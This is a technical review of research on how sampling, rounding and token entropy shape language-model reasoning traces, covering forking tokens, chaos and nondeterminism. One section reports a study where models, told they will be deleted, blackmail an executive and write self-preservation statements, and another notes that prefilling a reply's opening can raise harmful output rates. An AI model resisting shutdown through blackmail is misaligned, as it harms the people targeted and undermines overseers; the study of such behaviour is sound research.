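Sentence-level studies give up some precision to examine traces of thousands of tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They then drew 100 continuations at every sentence of these traces, which averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

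Removing a sentence and resampling can understate its importance, because the model often writes a paraphrase in its place. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations whose replacement sentence had a different meaning, which they checked using a second model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. They then compared the distribution of final answers in these continuations with the distribution that followed the original sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

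Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or turned back to an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations and recalled facts had smaller effects, although calculations alone made up a third of all sentences. The same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sampling error probably does not explain it, because the measured divergence tends to be too high when there are few usable replacements. Calculations had fewer of these than plans did, so the error should have made their effects look larger relative to those of plans.

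One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 takes only three binary digits (110). The chance of success, estimated from resampled continuations, fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose steeply at sentence 13, when the model switched to converting the number to decimal first. Resampling detected this rise because the continuations let the model carry out its new plan. Forcing the model to answer immediately at each sentence missed it, because forced answers reflect only what the text already supports and the conversion had not yet produced a result.

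*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applied resampling to larger models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. In the main scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations per sentence.

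Here a removed idea often came back later in the trace. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it no longer reappeared, and they defined a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this took. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them entirely hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects. When the researchers removed a sentence only once, all the categories looked about equally important.

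A trace can therefore contain a stated motive that has little influence on what the model does. Macar and colleagues limit this null result to the written statements, since the model might represent self-preservation internally without depending on those sentences.

They also compared two ways of inserting sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into a trace. They wrote some sentences by hand or took them from other traces, and resampled others from the model at the point of insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there after 25–28% of the handwritten or borrowed sentences, but after only 11% of the resampled ones. Resampled sentences also reduced blackmail much more, in some cases to zero. Inserting text that the model would be unlikely to write can therefore make a trace seem less path-dependent than it is.

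Influence can also be spread across many sentences. In another experiment, the researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each opening. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, was 30% less common when the prompt included a hint. The wrong answers came from many slightly biased choices rather than one decisive sentence.

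For a study of job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, but drew only one continuation from each sentence. They averaged the results over groups of similar sentences to find which kinds of statement changed the decision. Calling a candidate overqualified, for instance, made rejection more likely. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

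### Whether models plan an answer or decide as they write

In 2024 Bigelow and colleagues suggested that language models decide what to say as they go, whereas people usually have some intention before they speak. A person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" at the start of a story will correct the slip, but a language model might go on to write a story about a hole. Bigelow and colleagues made an exception for models with a hidden chain of thought.

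Forks support part of this claim. When a model samples, nothing in the network determines which token the random draw will pick. If the answer depends on the draw, it was not yet determined at that point. The false justifications that models list after a wrong "Yes" or "No" also suggest that they often adapt to what they have already written.

Resampling can show a fork whether or not the model had a plan. The model could have prepared two complete answers, with the next token determining which one it wrote. On CoinFlip, the answer was nearly certain before the model wrote anything, and Bigelow and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 "decides" it from the beginning. Across the tasks, about seven in ten responses had no change point.

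In the resilience results, the model's plans returned after the researchers had removed them. This also fits the idea that a model has tendencies that outlast any one sentence, but it may only mean that the prompt strongly suggests the plan, as emails about an affair and an imminent deletion probably do. In that case, a model that started afresh at every token would also keep returning to the plan.

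In long traces, some of the planning is in the text itself. Sentence 13 of the binary-digit problem is a plan, and the model follows it for many sentences. Bachmann and colleagues found that weaker models could solve problems they had previously failed when given as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's trace. So a written trace can guide later steps without any hidden plan, although this doesn't rule one out. Hidden states provide more direct evidence about whether there is one, since they can reveal an answer before it appears in the text.

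No experiment supports or refutes the comparison with people, because nobody can return a speaker to the middle of a sentence and sample the rest again. The GPT-3.5 data support only the narrower conclusion that, on a minority of questions, the answer was still undecided well into the response and a few words then settled it.

### What forks mean for safety tests

Bigelow and colleagues warned that safety tests could be unreliable if one token can change a model's behaviour, although none of their seven tasks tested safety. A test that samples each prompt once will miss most rare failures. If 2% of a model's responses to a prompt are harmful, a single sample has a 98% chance of missing the problem, and about 150 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures would be the same if the risk built up gradually and there were no forks. Repeated sampling from the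 start includes forks in proportion to how often they occur.

Forks matter more when something other than the model supplies part of the text. If an opening phrase appears in one response out of a hundred and leads to harm half the time, it adds only 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate in ordinary use. A user who can start the model's reply with that phrase raises the rate to 50%. In a long conversation, an earlier reply could have the same effect by accident. Testing for this requires sampling continuations from chosen points in the text, and taking more samples from the original prompt helps little.

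Greedy decoding gives only one response, which can be harmless even if most sampled responses are harmful. A test should therefore sample with the settings that users will have.

A single transcript is also poor evidence about why a model misbehaved. In the blackmail scenario, resampling suggested that the planning sentences had more influence than the sentences about survival, which a reader would naturally blame. Removing the survival sentences made almost no difference. Macar and colleagues started only from traces that ended in blackmail, so their results help explain those failures but don't show how often the models would blackmail someone.

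## Whether these shifts are chaos in the mathematical sense

In mathematics, only a system with no randomness can be chaotic, so it isn't chaos when a randomly drawn token sends a text toward a different answer. A model that always takes the most probable token has no randomness, but its tokens must eventually repeat, so they can't be chaotic either. A modified system that feeds a blend of tokens back into the model does appear to be chaotic.

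### What researchers mean by "chaotic"

Some writers use the word for the variety that random sampling produces. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) defends this variety in its title.

Others use "chaos" to mean that a run without randomness ends differently after a tiny disturbance. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, call a model chaotic where rounding errors dominate its response to a small change in the input. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) treats sensitivity to small changes as a typical characteristic of chaos. But sensitivity alone is a much weaker condition than chaos. The slightest push can determine which valley a ball at the top of a ridge rolls into, but the ball stops once it gets there.

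Chaos proper has three requirements besides determinism. The motion stays within bounds, it never settles into a repeating cycle, and small differences grow exponentially on average. The growth rate is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If two copies of a system start a distance d_0 apart and are d_t apart after t steps, the exponent is

λ = lim (1/t) · ln(d_t / d_0)

where d_0 goes to zero first and then t goes to infinity. With λ = 0.1, a small difference becomes ten times larger every 23 steps, so a difference of 10^−10 reaches 0.01 after about 184 steps. With a negative λ, differences die out.

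A positive exponent isn't enough to make a system chaotic. The balances of two savings accounts that earn 5% interest drift apart exponentially, with λ = 0.049, but they aren't chaotic because they grow without bound. A standard example of chaos is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole part. The result always stays between 0 and 1, and λ is ln 2, or about 0.693. If the starting number is irrational, the sequence never repeats, and two starting numbers that differ by a billionth give unrelated values after about 30 steps.

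### Why greedy text must eventually repeat

If a model decodes greedily and reads only the last L tokens, those tokens determine the next one. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L different windows of length L, so a long enough text must contain the same window twice. After the repeat, the model produces the same tokens as before, and the text cycles forever. Chaos requires motion that never repeats, so the token sequence can't be chaotic.

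The cycle may take a very long time to appear. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096, there are about 10^16,042 possible windows. Responses end long before that, when the model writes a stop token or reaches a length limit. The argument therefore rules out chaos under the strict definition, but it is little help in understanding a text of a few thousand tokens. Simulated weather also has a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision, but meteorologists reasonably call it chaotic.

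The Lyapunov exponent also can't be measured directly from text, because it describes how a very small difference grows. Simulated weather can start with such a difference, but two different texts must differ by at least one token. Researchers who look for exponential growth therefore disturb the network's internal numbers rather than the text.

### Disturbing the input of a reasoning model

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, ran this experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They added a tiny random change to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, and let the model write greedily. They then paired this run with runs from other tiny changes and tracked the distance between their hidden states (internal activations) at the last layer.

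In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first wrote the same tokens. The disturbance left them different only in their hidden states, and the distance between those states sometimes shrank, giving a negative growth rate. Once one token differed, each run was continuing a different text, and the distance rose quickly until it levelled off. The other 10% or so of pairs followed different patterns.

Jaca and colleagues tried to fit an exponential curve to the growth in distance before it levelled off. The fits were generally poor because the distance changed in jumps, and they concluded that the exponent can't be reliably estimated overall because tokens are discrete. They instead proposed measuring the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until two runs first differ. They treat a shorter time as a sign of stronger chaos.

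That interpretation is doubtful, because the first-divergence time also depends on how often the model's two leading tokens are nearly tied. A text with few near-ties would have a long first-divergence time even if disturbances grew quickly. After the first different token, the distance is between two different texts, so its rise doesn't measure the growth of a small disturbance.

Testing smaller disturbances would help distinguish the two explanations. If differences grow exponentially to some fixed size, making the disturbance 100 times smaller delays the split by ln(100)/λ tokens, or 46 tokens when λ = 0.1. If the hidden difference stays about the same size until it meets a near-tie, a disturbance 100 times smaller needs a tie about 100 times closer to cause a split, so the average wait should be roughly 100 times longer. The main experiments used disturbances between 0.00025 and 0.0005,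 which differ by only a factor of two. Jaca and colleagues could not use much smaller ones because the model's 16-bit numbers would round them away.

With a disturbance of 0.0001, they also limited how far back the model could attend. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between token positions.

| Attention window | What happened to the paired runs |
|---|---|
| One token | They never diverged, because nothing could carry the disturbance forward |
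| Very small | They diverged almost at once |
| Intermediate | They never diverged |
| Large enough to keep the prompt in view | They diverged after a delay |

With an intermediate window, the two runs wrote identical tokens until the disturbed prompt had left the window. After that, both runs had the same input and could not diverge, because choosing tokens had erased the disturbance. The experiment shows that attention carries disturbances forward, as the network's design already implies, but also that ordinary generation can easily lose them.

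The researchers measured how much each component of the network can stretch a small disturbance. Attention and the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, could both enlarge one at every layer. Normalization counteracts this by removing the part of the disturbance that points in the same direction as the state and scaling down the rest when the state is large. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, so they pass the disturbance on even when a block would have damped it.

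Together, these components made a disturbance grow over the first few layers, stay level through the middle and shrink near the end. The component measurements gave similar results on Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The disturbance's growth happens across a fixed number of layers while the model computes one token, whereas a Lyapunov exponent for generation would have to describe growth from token to token.

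Jaca and colleagues take the jumps, together with irregular patterns of return to similar hidden states, as signs that the model works near the edge of chaos. The evidence for sensitivity is good, but exponential divergence, the main requirement of chaos, fits the data poorly. The sample prompts were open-ended requests, such as a review of interstellar propulsion, so the experiment doesn't show how often a disturbance would change a final answer.

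### Feeding back a blend of tokens

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a system that never chooses a token. If the next token is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, the model's next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "yes" plus 0.4 times that of "no". A reasoning method called Soft Thinking uses a similar blend. In Jones's version the prompt stays fixed and each new blend replaces the previous one:

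x_next = Σ_w p(w | x) · e_w

where e_w is the embedding of token w and the probabilities come from the softmax at temperature T. Because the blend can vary continuously, there is no finite list of states that forces it to repeat. Two inputs can also be as close together as one likes, so the Lyapunov exponent has its usual meaning.

Whether a small difference grows depends on the derivative of this rule:

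derivative = (1/T) · Σ_p · J

J describes how strongly the network's final hidden state responds to its input. Σ_p is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities, and it is large when several tokens with different embeddings are likely. For models that use separate embeddings for input and output, a similar matrix replaces it. At a very high temperature, 1/T is small enough to shrink every difference. At a very low temperature, one token normally has nearly all the probability and Σ_p almost vanishes, so the system approaches greedy decoding, which must repeat. Chaos is most likely in between. In four long sweeps that varied only the temperature, Jones found chaos at settings from about 0.63 to 1.9, mixed with others that produced repeating loops.

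Jones tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, varying the temperature and sometimes adding a fixed "steering" vector to the internal activations. A setting counted as chaotic if the estimated exponent was above 0.001 and the state didn't repeat within 32 steps. In one map of 262,144 settings for the smallest model, 30% met both criteria. Jones followed 192 of these for 100,000 steps. By the end, 143 still hadn't reached a repeating cycle, while the other 49 had only been slow to settle.

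At one setting of these loops, the most probable tokens spelled "The existence" over and over. At a nearby setting, they alternated irregularly between paragraphs of "The question" and paragraphs of "The existence". The exponent there was 0.095, which means a difference would grow tenfold about every 24 steps.

Further evidence of chaos is that, as a setting changed, a repeating loop kept doubling in length, with the doublings coming closer together. The ratio between successive spacings approached about 4.669, the value Mitchell Feigenbaum found in simple chaotic systems. Jones also proved that some of the repeating loops exist. The evidence for the chaos itself is numerical, though much stronger than for ordinary generation.

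This doesn't show that ordinary generation is chaotic too. A chatbot feeds back one chosen token, so two runs that choose the same token add exactly the same input, whereas feeding back a blend preserves small differences between runs. A chatbot's context also grows with every token, while Jones kept it fixed. Jones also sampled normal answers to multiplication problems from Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts whose blended loops were chaotic, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for problem difficulty.

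### How rounding changes text at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, which is another name for greedy decoding, the same prompt often gives different texts in practice. This happens because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

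Thinking Machines Lab shows that the usual cause of varying results is batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Software divides up the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. An identical batch gives an identical result, but users cannot control how many other people are sending requests. Many people instead blame the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish.

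These differences matter when the two leading tokens have almost equal raw scores. If token a leads token b, and rounding changes their scores by Δ_a and Δ_b, then b overtakes a when

Δ_b − Δ_a > z_a − z_b

Du, Khan and colleagues tested this in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) by running the same models in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 keeps fewer digits. Between 8 and 16, for example, it can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so scores of 10.00 and 10.02 both become 10 and tie, while in FP16 they remain different.

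Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, between 49% and 100% of the greedy responses differed between formats. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 responses to mathematics problems differed, and 30 of those first diverged at an exact tie in BF16. The rounding error built up inside the network was about the same size whether or not the token changed. Whether it changed depended on the gap between the two leading tokens, which supports the near-tie explanation over steady exponential growth. Near-ties are only part of the explanation, because in the other 29 responses the gap at the first different token was at least 0.001 and earlier errors had accumulated.

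If two tokens tie for first place, no token has more than half of the probability, so next-token entropy is at least 0.693 nats. Rounding therefore mostly affects high-entropy tokens, which may or may not be forks.

The effect also occurs in large models. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 992 texts then diverged from one another at later near-ties. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

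Higher precision also helps. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH500, the texts differed for more than 90% of problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. Rounding moved these probabilities by about three percentage points, which is not negligible.

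The same model's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. Random attempts at 30 problems with a 50% chance of success on each would vary by the same amount. So rounding may change a greedy run over a long reasoning trace about as much as drawing a new sample would.

Shorter answers are usually more stable. When Jones reduced the batch size from 16 to 8 for ordinary greedy reasoning on 256 school mathematics problems, only 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers changed. Total accuracy can stay about the same even when individual answers change. Du and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27% in one format and 28% in the other, although 19 of the 100 problems switched between right and wrong.

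The greedy base path is the part of a resampling experiment most at risk. A researcher who regenerates it on another machine may get a different one, so it is safer to save its tokens and reuse them.

### Separating rounding from sampling

A researcher who controls the model can separate the two effects by changing one thing at a time. Sampling software picks tokens using a stream of random numbers, which the researcher can save and reuse.

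| Random numbers | Batch and hardware | What causes any difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | A software fault or an uncontrolled setting |
| Same | Different | Rounding |
| Different | Same | Sampling |
| Different | Different | Both |

It is best to save the random numbers themselves and assign one to each token position. Yuan and colleagues note that fixing the seed (the starting value of the random number generator) is not always enough, because a different order of computation can change the sequence of numbers. Runs at temperature zero need no random numbers, so comparing them across batch sizes measures only the effect of rounding. For each pair of runs, the researcher should record the first token that differs, the gap between the two leading tokens at that position, and whether the final answers differ.

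In one such comparison, Jones ran three reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, twice on each of 256 problems, using the same random numbers for each position but different batch sizes. Depending on the model, 10% to 22% of answers changed. None of the 132 changes occurred in the 477 cases where both runs finished within the length limit. But those problems were probably easier, and answers still changed in a smaller follow-up with a higher limit, so rounding may matter for long, difficult reasoning.

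Rounding may change individual runs but leave the outcome distribution almost the same. To check this, a researcher can draw new continuations from the same point on several hardware settings and compare the share that ends in each answer. With 200 continuations per setting and a true share of 50%, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If the standard deviation across settings is close to that, there is no sign of a rounding effect. If it is 10 points, rounding or some other difference between the settings contributes about √(10² − 3.5²) = 9.4 points.

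This calculation casts doubt on a claim by Yuan and colleagues that rounding adds variation to sampled accuracy scores. With 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the scores of their four models varied by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points across six settings in BF16. Sampling alone could produce variation of up to 2.3 points. One model had no variation in FP32, which suggests that the settings shared their random numbers. Rounding in BF16 may simply have made the runs diverge, so that they varied like ordinary independent samples.

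Users of a commercial service can't control the batch, but they can estimate the size of the effect if the service still accepts a temperature of zero. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes repeating each prompt at least 50 times at temperature zero and measuring how much the texts vary. The user then runs a stable local model at a range of known temperatures and finds the one that gives the same amount of variation. The matching temperature depends on the local model, since some models have more near-ties than others.

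Sampling usually changes wording much more than the variation that remains at temperature zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave distinct texts in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new text.

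## Reading next-token probabilities as a time series

Resampling one response can require generating thousands of continuations, but recording the model's next-token probabilities as it writes adds almost no computation. In order, these probabilities form a time series. Researchers have used these series to predict wrong answers, to choose where to restart a response and to train models. On mathematics, the series predicts errors better than chance, but it is poor at identifying which token determined the answer.

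### What a single generation contains

Next-token entropy describes a position before the model fills it. The probability of the token that the model then writes, x_t, gives another series, usually expressed as surprisal:

surprisal_t = −ln p_t(x_t)

If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the surprisal is 0.105 nats for the likely token and 2.303 nats for the unlikely one. Entropy is the probability-weighted average of these surprisals, so it is 0.325 nats whichever token the model writes. Only surprisal therefore shows when sampling has picked an unlikely token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so its surprisal never exceeds the entropy.

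An analyst can summarise either series by its average, slope, highest peak or largest jump from one token to the next. Suppose six tokens have entropies of 0.02, 0.01, 1.40, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.65 nats. The average is 0.40, the peak is 1.40, the largest jump is 1.39, and a fitted straight line rises by 0.06 per token. The peak and the largest jump both occur at the third token. If the model was choosing among words such as "so" and "thus" at that point, both measures reflect only uncertainty about wording.

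### Two meanings of "forking token"

Bigelow and colleagues find forking tokens by resampling, while Wang and colleagues use the term for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The entropy definition guarantees that a fifth of all tokens are forks, or about 800 in a trace of 4,000. Using resampling, Bigelow and colleagues found an abrupt change in only about three in ten of GPT-3.5's responses.

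Wang and colleagues tested whether high-entropy tokens behave differently from the rest. On problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, they set one temperature for high-entropy positions and another for all other positions. Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy more at high-entropy positions, while raising it did more damage at the other positions, where it could turn the text into nonsense.

Both results would be likely even if no token were a fork. Lowering the temperature hardly affects a position where one token has a probability of 99.9%. Raising it there makes the model more likely to write other tokens, which are mostly mistakes, such as a wrong word ending. A high-entropy position usually has several acceptable tokens. The experiment suggests that some variety at high-entropy positions helps the model, but it doesn't show which of those positions change the answer.

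### Training on high-entropy tokens alone

The best-known result in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. The usual method updates the model using every token, but Wang and colleagues used only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

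| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on only the top 20% of tokens did not hurt the smallest model and improved the two larger ones. Training on only the other 80% made accuracy much worse. Using the top 20% also made responses 24% to 61% longer, so part of the gain may come from extra reasoning. Wang and colleagues found an advantage for Llama-3.1-8B too, but they consider it less convincing because the model scored poorly either way.

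The other tokens matter so little in large part because many of them produce almost no training signal. In the basic form of this training, the push on a written token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.999 gets 1/500 of the push that a token at 0.5 gets. About half of the tokens that Wang and colleagues measured were nearly certain, so leaving those out discards little of the signal. This does not explain why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues attribute that to greater exploration during training.

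*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much training changed its log-probability on mathematics problems. Half of the total change fell on 5% of the tokens, which the guide calls forks. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because the log-probability of a token with probability 0.999 can rise by at most 0.001 nats. The result shows where the model had room to change, but calling those tokens forks would require evidence about what happens when the model writes a different token in their place.

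The training method also works less well outside mathematics. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) reproduced the advantage on AIME 2024 but not on questions about images. On those questions, training on the highest-entropy tokens gave worse results than training on all tokens and only slightly better results than training on a random selection.

### How often high entropy marks a change in the answer

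Most high-entropy tokens seem to be choices of wording. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used to plan the solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the model might write "company" or "company's". Its method uses entropy only to pick candidates, then substitutes tokens and generates continuations to see which substitutions matter.

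Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split entropy into parts to separate connectives from the rest of the text. Let s be the total probability of connectives and formatting tokens at some position. The entropy is then exactly

H = H_b(s) + s · H_S + (1 − s) · H_C

Here H_b(s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token is a connective, H_S is the uncertainty about which connective, and H_C is the uncertainty among all other tokens. In one of their examples, H_C is 0.08 nats at one position and 1.34 at another, yet the total entropy is higher at the first. This could happen if the next token at the first position had a 50% chance of being a connective, with five connectives equally likely. The total would then be 0.693 + 0.805 + 0.040 = 1.54 nats, even though the choice among the other tokens was nearly certain.

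Connectives and formatting made up 26–41% of the high-entropy set in models trained on mathematics or on the output of a reasoning model, but at most 3% in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families. Connectives still matter, because "wait" and "so" can introduce different continuations. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats of mutual information between a connective and the next token of content, so the choice of connective did affect what followed. This measurement doesn't show whether the choice affected the final answer.

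*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using one solution by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open reasoning model. At each of 128 line breaks, it estimates the chance of a correct answer from 16 continuations. It then uses two methods to choose ten line breaks each. The first is based on high average surprisal, which the paper calls entropy. The second is based on changes in the model's answer when it is repeatedly interrupted and asked for its answer so far.

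The changes in the chance of success added up to 0.44 at the ten places chosen by surprisal and 1.56 at those chosen by asking for the answer. Six of the places chosen by surprisal came after the chance of success had settled at 100%. This is one illustrative trace, and with 16 continuations many of the smaller changes may be noise. Averaging surprisal over a whole line also dilutes the effect of any one uncertain token. But in a wider test, a method that tracked the model's current answer ranked ahead of the entropy method on all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

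Entropy still contains some information. The same paper notes that TreeRL, a training method that branches at surprising tokens, scored 2.1 percentage points higher than with random branching.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, tested whether the text after a high-entropy token matters. They split traces from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at such tokens, removed one or more segments from the end, and had the model answer from what remained. On MATH500, removing the last segment cut reasoning tokens by 26.8% and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four cut tokens by 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Many late high-entropy tokens therefore began a check or a second attempt that didn't change the answer.

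A drop in entropy is no better as a sign that a reasoning step is correct. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much average entropy fell from one step to the next in solutions where people had marked the first mistake. It used AUROC to measure how well these drops separated correct steps from mistakes. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random correct step shows a larger drop than a random mistaken one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, the result was between 0.49 and 0.53. Other models had written the solutions, so the test may understate how informative a model's entropy is about its own mistakes.

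Researchers still disagree about what these series measure. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings and reports no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or whether low-entropy tokens carry meaning.

### Confident mistakes

A model can also make a mistake while almost certain of every token. In a small experiment described in the blog post *Beyond the Fork*, Cui (2025) looked for these "silent errors" in more than 300,000 tokens from a 3-billion-parameter model, defining them as tokens where the model had low entropy but a stronger model strongly disagreed. They were more common in responses with wrong answers. However, many of the highest-scoring examples were line breaks and mathematical formatting, where the stronger model may simply have preferred another style.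 Words such as "To" and "First" also scored highly, and Cui interprets them as premature commitments to a line of reasoning.

A mistake that the model makes confidently is usually not a fork, because a token that was nearly certain to appear can hardly change the distribution of outcomes. If a model confidently writes a false statement that leads to a wrong answer, its chance of success was already low just before that statement. Resampling would show a low success rate both before and after it. So low entropy is not evidence that a token is correct.

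### Thirty features of a reasoning trace

Even if single tokens are unreliable, the whole series might predict whether an answer is right. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tested this with three measures at every token:

U_D = −Σ_w p(w) ln p(w)

U_C = p(y) · (1 − p(y))

U_E ≈ ‖∇_θ p(y)‖²

Distributional uncertainty, U_D, is entropy. Committal uncertainty, U_C, depends only on the probability of a target y. It is highest, at 0.25, when p(y) is 0.5, and falls to 0.0475 when p(y) is either 0.95 or 0.05, so a low value does not always mean that the target was likely.

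Epistemic uncertainty, U_E, measures how much p(y) would change if the model's parameters θ changed slightly. Grünefeld and colleagues treat it as an estimate of how well the training data determined the prediction. It requires an extra calculation through the network at each token, which users of a commercial service can't do.

Each measure has two versions. The target is the next token in the trace channel and the model's final answer in the answer channel. The answer-channel measures describe how uncertain the model would be about that final answer if it had to give it immediately. They are therefore available only after the response is complete and, unlike the outcome distribution, cover only the answer the model reached.

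These three measures and two channels give six series. Grünefeld and colleagues summarised each series by its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a fitted straight line, and r², which measures how well the line fits. For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression to predict from these 30 features whether the answer was correct, and tested it on responses held out of training.

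The datasets were GSM8K and ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems. The table compares the AUROC of the 30 features with that of Self-Certainty, a 2025 method that scores a response by how far its next-token distributions are from uniform.

| Model | GSM8K, 30 features | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, 30 features | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
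| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen-3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

On GSM8K, the features predicted correctness moderately well for every model. On ProntoQA, they were close to chance for Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, even though Qwen-2.5 had the best result on GSM8K. The features also had an advantage in the comparison with Self-Certainty, because the regression learned from labelled answers for each model and dataset, whereas Self-Certainty is a fixed formula.

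The answer channel contributed little, since using the trace channel alone lowered the GSM8K results by at most about 0.02. Entropy in the trace channel, the measure easiest to estimate from ordinary token probabilities, scored between 0.684 and 0.788 on its own. U_E did better than entropy on GSM8K for both Llama models and the DeepSeek model, so a user without access to the model's internals would lose some accuracy.

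Prediction also worked early, with an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens on GSM8K. This could help a system stop bad responses early. But ordinary models often solve school math problems in a few hundred tokens, so for some of these models the first 300 tokens may be most of the trace.

Wrong responses generally had higher entropy throughout. Grünefeld and colleagues' abstract and detailed results describe entropy falling more steeply in correct traces, but their discussion contradicts this by linking a steeper slope to incorrect ones. In Llama-3.1, the decline was closer to a straight line in correct traces, while in the reasoning models it was closer to one in incorrect traces.

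In the answer channel, U_E was lower for wrong answers. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that these answers were closer to what the model had seen in training. U_E may also have been lower because these answers had low probabilities during the trace. The gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of ln p(y), so it tends to shrink as p(y) approaches zero, whatever the training data contained.

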